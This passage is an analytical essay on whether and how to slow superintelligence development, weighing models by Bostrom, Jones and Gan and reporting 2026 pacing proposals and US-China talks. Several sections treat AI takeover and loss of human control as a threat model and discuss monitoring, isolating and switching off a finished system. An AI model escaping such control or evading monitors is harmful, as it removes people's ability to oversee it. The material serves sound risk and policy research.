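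Trammell and Aschenbrenner get less definite results for risks that come from developing new technologies. If each discovery carries the same risk whether it comes early or late, speed doesn't directly change the total risk. If making several discoveries at once is more dangerous than making them one at a time, faster growth can increase the total. Halting progress altogether is the safest choice when all the risk comes from new discoveries, although it is fatal in the model of pure state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also leaves out safety researchers' ability to make a particular discovery less dangerous before it happens, which is what makes waiting attractive in Binder's model.

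In a December 2025 summary of a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to the newer version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business article, this rate may be finite but remains positive if there is any state risk. The article concludes that slowing down is almost always a mistake, which doesn't follow. If the lowest-risk rate is positive, stopping forever isn't the safest choice, but that rate could still be much lower than the current one.

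The result also depends on what richer societies do with their wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that bad enough policy could reverse it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes such a case, in which advanced AI drives growth but does nothing to reduce existential risk, so faster growth makes extinction more likely. The time period matters too. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, one commenter noticed that many of the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years. Faster growth seemed to *increase* the risk of extinction over the first hundred years, which is the period people usually have in mind when they argue about AI.

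Delaying superintelligence is also different from slowing all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their basic result applies only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally. In their example, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Superintelligence could fit this example if safety research takes a fixed number of years however fast AI develops. A society could then delay superintelligence while continuing to develop vaccines, pathogen monitoring and narrow AI tools, and their argument against stagnation would apply only if the delay held back those protections too.

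## Ordinary deaths as part of the background risk

The models in the previous section count deaths only if everybody dies. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. A superintelligence that could cure ageing might save most of the people who lived to see it. Counting these deaths makes waiting look much more dangerous. Ord's figures imply about a 9% chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI over a century, whereas nearly everyone now alive will die within that century unless medicine improves enormously.

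Bostrom's 2026 case for building superintelligence rests on these individual deaths because he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist regardless of what anyone chooses.

### The surgery comparison

Bostrom imagines a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months. The chance of dying on any one day is small, but it keeps rising. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gains many healthy years. Bostrom thinks people alive today are in a similar position, because ageing will kill them if nothing else does. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he points out that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence.

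His simplest model gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching now raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. At a risk of 90%, the average person has a nine in ten chance of dying immediately but can still expect 140 more years on average, far more than 40.

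The limit depends heavily on how much life people gain, and the 97% figure assumes a cure for ageing that nobody has yet found. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) · 60 > 40, and the limit falls to about 33%. If it also makes life twice as good, the limit rises to about 67%.

The inequality doesn't include the risk of extinction from other causes. If humanity had no chance of dying out without AI, a launch with a 90% transition risk would raise the extinction risk from zero to 90% and still pass Bostrom's test. Hoffman, by contrast, claims that AI would make humanity safer overall.

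### When to launch

Bostrom then lets humanity wait while safety research lowers the transition risk. This resembles Binder's model, but the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. It uses four numbers:

- m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, which is 1/1400, or about 0.07%.
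- p₀ is the transition risk if the launch happens today.
- k is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If it removes a fraction g of the risk each year, k = −ln(1 − g).

The best wait, in years, is:

t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise, it is best to wait until the transition risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%. The last column adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future.

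| Risk removed by safety work each year | Transition risk at launch | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
| 2% | 50% | None | 21.6 years |

Without discounting, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, as in Binder's model. If safety work removes only 2% of the risk each year, a year's delay lowers the transition risk by one percentage point, but 2.5% of people die during that year. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress and are mostly under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. A starting risk of 95% with progress of 10% a year gives a wait of about 15 years, while a starting risk of 10% gives none.

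Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the centuries people might gain but hardly changes how bad it is to die tomorrow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 2% a year, a person who doesn't discount should therefore launch immediately, while someone who discounts at 3% should wait more than 20 years.

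Bostrom also adjusts for how good life would be after a successful launch. In the example with a 50% starting risk, progress of 10% a year and 3% discounting, the best wait was 11.3 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if it were infinitely good, the best wait would be 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Bostrom then allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. With the middle value he takes from health economics for this effect, the best wait rises again to just over eight years.

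These waits are much shorter than they would be if the only aim were to avoid extinction. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the background extinction hazard is 0.1% a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 38 years and a total extinction risk of 4.6%. Waiting 9.4 years, as in Bostrom's undiscounted model, gives a total risk of about 19%.

The wait Bostrom calculates is also short partly because he simplifies by spreading deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. Using 0.8% in the formula roughly doubles the undiscounted wait, from 9.4 years to nearly 20. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since more people would die each year as today's population aged.

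#### Waiting at the end

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety progress speeds up once a superintelligence is ready to launch, because researchers can study the real system. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

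This advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, which nobody has measured. It also requires people to keep a finished superintelligence under control while they study it, and to resist pressure to release it. If they can't, hurrying to that stage gives up years of safety research for no benefit.

Bostrom also considers tests whose results can change the launch date. In his model, a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Developers should launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. But these tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they help only if developers will act on bad results.

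### Who gains most from an early launch

In the earlier example, which counted only extinction risk, building AI was worst for people with few years left. Counting ordinary deaths reverses this, because a person with 10 years left has little to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

If the starting risk is 50%, safety work removes 10% of it a year, and nobody discounts the future, Bostrom's formula implies that people with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, and people with 70 years left about 14 years. The very ill are in much the same position as the old, and people whose lives are miserable also have less to lose.

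Many philosophers and economists think policy should give extra weight to the worse off. Bostrom argues that this would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. One could object that people who have lived 70 years have had a full life, and that the interests of the young should come first. Bostrom accepts that putting the young first would favour a considerably later launch, but he thinks later years seem less valuable only because illness and loneliness often spoil them.

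He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but not that they would gamble on superintelligence. People so unwilling to give up a month might well refuse a gamble that could kill them.

### Jones's economic models

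The economist Charles Jones had earlier reached a related result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024). He asks how large a one-off extinction risk society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and even infinite consumption adds little. The table shows the highest acceptable extinction risk in two cases, one where AI only speeds up growth and one where it also halves the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

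| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%, and with γ at 3, only 2.6%. Longer lives can justify more risk because, as Jones puts it, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A rich person may have little use for more money but can still enjoy another hundred years.

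Jones's limits are lower than Bostrom's mainly because doubling life expectancy is a much smaller gain than multiplying it by 35. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year in these figures. With a lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more of the future is at stake, but rises above 90% if AI halves mortality, because future generations would live longer too. Concern for future people is therefore not always a reason for caution in his model.

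In this model, the choice is between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better while the risk can still be reduced. An online extension by Houlden (2024), *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. In August 2025 he corrected an error in its code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

#### The case for spending on safety

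Jones's later work starts from the same concern for people alive today but reaches a much more cautious conclusion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and asks what safety is worth. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US annual output per person, about $85,000.

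In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national output on safety would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, although in about a third of them the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations.

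Someone who accepts a large risk for the sake of longer lives should therefore also be willing to spend a great deal to reduce it. Jones's two models are consistent, because a gamble can be worth taking even if a safer version of it would be much better.

The medical benefits may also arrive later than the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that progress depends on many linked tasks, so the ones AI can't yet do will hold back the gains. An attacker needs to disrupt only one of those tasks. Bostrom likewise expects clinical trials to slow the benefits of AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. If life extension arrived 20 years after a successful launch, Bostrom's limit with 3% discounting would fall from 44% to about 21%.

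### Whether extinction is worse than everyone dying

If everyone alive today dies of old age, their children and grandchildren can carry on, but nobody can if superintelligence kills everyone. Bostrom's person-affecting calculation gives no weight to this difference, although he emphasised it in his earlier work on existential risk. Jones acknowledges a similar problem with his model. It treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

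In an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a conclusion that follows from only one part of someone's values isn't enough to determine what that person should do.

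One critic in the discussion applied this reasoning to earlier generations. With 40 years to live and 1,400 to gain, they should by the same logic have risked humanity's survival for a 3% chance of success. The critic argued that humanity would have gone extinct after a few such gambles.

Even a moderate concern for humanity's survival lowers the limit on x. Suppose the average person values that survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The launch is then worthwhile only if x is below 1360/(1400 + W). The limit falls from 97% to about 49% if W is 1,400 years, and to about 9% if W is 14,000 years.

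Bostrom replied to his critics that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. One participant cited a survey in which people asked directly about human extinction didn't find it uniquely bad. But giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. Few voters would be indifferent if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive could still live out a happy life.

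Many people also want their children to outlive them. Bostrom expects family members' concerns for each other to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one to save her. This is a fair answer about timing, but it doesn't address the wish that the world should continue, which Bostrom agreed would require a separate analysis of extinction risk.

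The models also treat immediate death as the worst outcome. If superintelligence might leave many people permanently enslaved, the acceptable risk would be lower.

### Consent to the operation

The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote *Full speed ahead!* in response to Bostrom's paper and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doesn't demand that everyone on Earth agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should.

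He also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model maximises. He expects them to find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and patients with a fatal illness do accept much larger risks. But a healthy 30-year-old is not much like such a patient, and the model does not account for a preference against gambling with the whole world.

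Bostrom replied in the online discussion that analysing an operation can help a patient choose without taking the choice away. The same kind of analysis could inform voters, governments or whoever else ought to decide. He is right about the model's purpose, but his reply doesn't answer the earlier objection that people may refuse a gamble even if it improves their odds.

Häggström's harshest criticism is that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying it was only what the person-affecting view implied. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but he also says without qualification that superintelligence is like surgery rather than Russian roulette, and he offers a slogan about moving quickly. Häggström fears that policymakers will remember those parts, and they probably will.

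### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader in the online discussion concluded from this that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable in return for 1,400-year lives, then so is definitely killing 97% of people to give such lives to the other 3%. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous. But it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the first plan is worse.

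Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. He also said that a lottery leaves some people with far more life than others, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

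The reply about equality has some force, since extinction affects everyone equally. The distinction between killing and allowing progress helps a company less if it launches the deadly system itself. The more detailed models don't remove the difficulty. With a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 5% a year, the undiscounted timing model still favours launching at a 32% risk. The corresponding plan would be certain to kill about 2.6 billion of the world's eight billion people.

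### Other cures, and pauses that go wrong

The case for hurrying weakens if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of ordinary medicine cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would today. He treats this as a variation on his main models and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Someone who wants to save the people now dying of old age should compare superintelligence with a large programme of research on ageing, perhaps using narrower AI. Such a programme might help many of them without the transition risk.

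Bostrom also warns that a pause might not produce the safety progress his models assume. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A ban might drive research underground or towards less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into military projects. Like McAleese, he worries about a hardware overhang. Enforcing a long ban could require a powerful and perhaps oppressive authority.

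A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If each new group of leaders were healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, they could keep postponing the launch while old and sick people went on dying.

These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and some could arise without a pause. For example, companies and armies already have reasons to race in secret. He thinks the risks are smaller if a leading developer uses its head start for extra safety work, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

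## Options between racing and abstaining

Suppose humanity's extinction risk this century is 9% if nobody ever builds superintelligence, 7% if companies race to build it, and 4% if they do ten years of safety research first. Someone who considers only racing and abstaining will choose racing, because 7% is less than 9%. But racing carries three percentage points more risk than building carefully, which amounts to 240 million additional expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. Developers can't excuse those deaths by pointing to the 9% risk of abstaining, because they could have done the safety research first.

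Opponents of AI can also make the mistake of comparing only two options. They may show that abstaining is safer than building at once, but waiting and then building may be safer than either.

Even the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison has more than two choices. Bostrom says the patient should consider whether a more skillful surgeon might become available. If the current surgeon knew that one might, but offered only surgery today or no surgery, that would mislead the patient, even if surgery today was better than none.

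Under the rule against imposing avoidable risk, racing at a 7% risk is wrong if people can reduce the risk to 4%. Often, though, they can only try to reduce it. Suppose an attempt to slow down might collapse and leave less careful developers in the lead, raising the risk to 10%. Trying is then safer than racing only if it has a more than 50% chance of working. But if a failed attempt would merely restart the race at 7%, any chance of success would justify trying.

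### How the options work

One option is to develop protective tools, such as pathogen monitoring and DNA screening, before the AI systems that make them necessary. Researchers call this differential technological development. It requires money more than prohibitions, so rivals have little reason to object. But if companies keep racing, superintelligence may arrive before the tools do. The transition to superintelligence will also be no safer unless some of the tools help people test and control AI.

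A ban limited to superintelligence would let developers keep building weaker and narrower systems. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, wrote in an online comment that he would happily support a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. He said he would oppose a general ban or pause, partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits.

Such a ban has to specify where superintelligence begins, and nobody can tell before training a system exactly what it will be able to do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence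 Metric* (2026) points out that he did not say what "well enough" would mean or who would check.

Perplexity alone would be a poor limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Perplexity scores also depend on a company's training data and on how its models split up text, which makes it difficult to compare companies.

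Other proposals concern computing power, which companies divide among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forecasting group defines pacing as controlling when AI above a chosen level of capability appears in a given country or worldwide. Gan describes the group's four options:

- Developers stop improving their best models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers.
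- Compute floors reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. With the group's example shares of 70% and 25%, at most 5% would remain for making models more capable.
- Developers do their AI research with models that are nine months old, so that each new model does less to speed up the next.
- Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government caps it, for example at a 1% existential risk per month.

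A 1% monthly cap would still allow a total risk of about 30% if three companies stayed at the limit for a year.

Gan also considers a pause in which developers shift the freed computing power to safety research. The table compares the main options, including Bostrom's late pause.

| Option | Transition risk | Background risk | Forgone protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective and narrow AI first | Falls only if the tools also make AI safer | Falls as the tools come into use | Almost none |
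| Ban on superintelligence alone | None while the ban holds | Keeps accumulating, though narrower AI may lower it | Whatever only superintelligence could provide |
| Pause with safety research | Falls if the research succeeds | Accumulates during the pause | New protection arrives late |
| Compute floors | Falls if safety research works, but may rise if it doesn't | Accumulates for the extra months | New protection arrives late, but customers keep existing AI |
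| Cap on monthly hazard | Stays under a monthly limit | Accumulates for as long as safety research needs | May arrive years late |
| Late pause before deployment | Falls if developers can safely hold and study the system | Rises very little | Arrives slightly late |

Governments could combine several of these options. They could also prepare without choosing yet, as *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends. They would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if that proves necessary. This gives up little, but it works only if governments recognise the danger in time. Pachocki thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in its own training as early as 2027, which might leave governments very little time.

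### Gan's model of pacing

Gan's November 2026 paper has the most detailed comparison of these rules. He models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. The model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. AI speeds up its own research, so at full speed capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast. The second half of the rise takes only the last three months.

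The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which may or may not lead to extinction. Its monthly hazard is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and dF/dt is how fast it is rising. Gan calls h(F) the state hazard, the danger per month of operating an existing model. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

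Gan uses "state hazard" to mean only the danger from AI already in use, and his model contains no background risk. The term is easy to confuse with background risk because Bostrom's state risks included nuclear war and asteroids.

Slowing down doesn't change the total step hazard, because the company still makes the same capability gains. But it increases the total state hazard, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A slower pace therefore helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time.

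#### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Regulation with independent risk assessors would cut that chance to about 40%. If the leader halted, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

To work out how productive safety research is, Gan assumes the regulation would have the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start. A fall from 75% to 40% then implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan says he is showing what the group's judgments imply, not estimating the real risk.

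#### Keeping both a safety limit and a deadline

Gan then asks whether a government could promise both to keep the hazard under a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year. His ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling.

Getting the risk under the ceiling would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, but the company also has to develop the model in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

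His best solution is for the company to spend a year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company then needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest to keep improving safety.

Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, which Gan calls the plan's productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75% figure is based on more productive safety research than the 8% figure.

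The plan reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%. Customers would get no service at all for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is this small only because the services that follow are much more valuable. Hospitals and laboratories might lose AI tools they use to detect outbreaks, so a government would probably want to reserve some computing power for them.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another plan sacrifices less service. The company does only safety research for seven and a half months, then resumes development while giving customers about 39% of its computing power. This reduces services over five years by 4.1% and also leaves an 8% risk.

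#### How much depends on the assumptions

Many people would reject the 75% starting figure. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 5%, reducing it in the same proportion would leave about 0.3%. On Ord's figures, a year's delay would add about 0.1 percentage points of background risk, so the plan would still reduce total risk by a lot.

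The plan is much more sensitive to errors about safety research. It relies on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. In a version with only state hazard, Gan finds that if half of that knowledge is lost, safety research must be more productive than he assumes for the plan to deliver the promised results.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. In that case, compute floors raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer operating dangerous models. Making companies do research with older models raises it by 16.8 points.

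A cap on hazard and a set of compute floors also fail in different ways when safety research is less productive than expected. If it is half as productive, Gan's cap delays AI by 25 months instead of 12. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months, and a government worried about rivals might give up the cap. With compute floors, the dates stay the same but the risk is higher.

Floors look more dependable than the cap in Gan's tests. Across ten versions of the model, floors lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the cap's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. A monthly cap alone is also a weak guarantee, because staying at Gan's cap for all 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe.

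#### An early pause or a late one

In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause with safety research works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A later pause is better only if early knowledge loses its value and safety research becomes more productive as models improve. In one such case, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

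Bostrom prefers a pause near the end of development because he expects rapid safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. But in Gan's model, running the newest system for one more month just before the end of the full-speed path carries a risk of roughly 40%, even if the company has stopped developing stronger ones. A late pause makes sense if developers can isolate the system or switch it off between tests, but not if studying it means leaving it free to act.

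### What companies and governments did in 2026

According to IFP, a policy institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down, and someone could support developing them without wanting to slow down yet.

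PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It used the time to make its research environments more secure and expand its monitoring. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold at the time. Two weeks is long enough to fix known security problems but far too short for the kind of research that Gan models.

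Pachocki called for coordinated limits in an essay on September 6, arguing that companies had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed. Mink notes in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that OpenAI had launched Astra only days earlier with confident claims about the model's alignment.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was improving faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and that slowing down could allow another year or two for safety research and testing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours.

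*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei also wanted tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying American models, to keep democracies as far ahead as possible. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering. Combining a slowdown with these restrictions may make it more acceptable in Washington, but gives China less reason to join.

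Companies have found it easier to endorse pacing than to agree on how to do it. OpenAI says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. That is a good principle, but until governments act, each company decides for itself.

The American and Chinese governments have started talking. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI.

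That agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't slow the development of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

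Trump's position is unclear. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027.

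### Rivals, lost benefits and stored-up computing power

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. But Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones, for example by training on the answers of American models. IFP estimated that American companies' advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead, and that such copying closes about half of that gap.

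If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Releases would be delayed, but capability inside the American companies would keep growing. If American companies cut their use of computing power instead, ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each improvement takes many times more computing power than the last and China is short of chips.

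These estimates rest on little evidence about how much copying helps, and the lead may not last. The Brussels Times argues that China has good reasons to refuse a slowdown, because it seems to be closing the gap and is building power stations much faster. The United States may therefore be able to pause briefly without losing its lead, but a long pause would probably require an agreement.

Losing a lead in AI doesn't necessarily increase extinction risk, but it does if the new leader is less careful or if a closer race makes everyone hurry. A government may have other reasons to want to stay ahead, but those reasons don't show that racing is safer for humanity.

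Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies haven't learned to use the AI they already have. In one survey, 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but in almost every business function, fewer than 10% used AI agents. This argument is good for office work but weaker for medicine, where a more capable system might find a treatment that existing systems can't, and people would die waiting for it.

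Sanders and the AI Futures Project also worry about a hardware overhang, because companies with stored-up computing power could advance dangerously fast once a pause ended.

In Gan's model, a year-long pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The company waits with a fairly safe AI, then uses its extra computing power to get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about 13 months raises the risk, because the company is then waiting with a more dangerous AI.

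But this result assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends only on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly the company gets there. People who have to test several huge improvements in a few weeks will probably miss more problems. Governments could reduce this danger by ending a pause gradually, for example with compute floors that fall over time.

### Enforcement, conflict and concentrated power

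Inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power and can tell training from running models for customers, but Gan notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A company could therefore formally meet a floor on safety research while changing little. A cap on hazard is even harder to enforce, because assessors would have to estimate a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

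*Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules could also drive development to countries with less oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a way to limit this. Governments would require advance approval for risky projects and make data centres report how people use them. An international agency would certify countries' rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

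This would work only while uncertified countries couldn't make the chips themselves. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking, but he says it is trying to build its own supply. That lag might be long enough for a temporary pause but not for a permanent ban. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which would be useful even if neither government wants to slow down yet.

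Refusing to sell chips is also much less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre. Suppose enforcing a pause adds a 1% chance of nuclear war, and one such war in fifty ends in extinction. Enforcement then adds only 0.02 percentage points of extinction risk, far less than the three points that careful development removed in the opening example. But if the war would kill five billion people, a 1% chance of it means 50 million expected deaths. That is still fewer than the 240 million expected deaths prevented by a three-point reduction in extinction risk, but too many to justify a pause that achieved little.

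A slowdown might also give too much power to whoever controls it. Under the 2025 proposal, the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in one joint project. This could end the race among their companies, but a few governments would then control the most powerful AI. If they used it to dominate everyone else, humanity might survive but lose much of what people wanted to protect.

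Existing companies could benefit too. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, points out that most business customers don't use the newest models. The leading companies could make more money by selling what they already have, while new rules might hurt their cheaper competitors. This is a good reason not to let those companies write the rules, though it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

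Racing can concentrate power as well, since the winner might be a single company that has a superintelligence and that no government can restrain. A slowdown is less likely to concentrate power if several countries share control of it, outsiders can inspect the work, and the limits expire unless governments renew them. But with an expiry date, a company that dislikes the limits can prepare to race again on the day they end.
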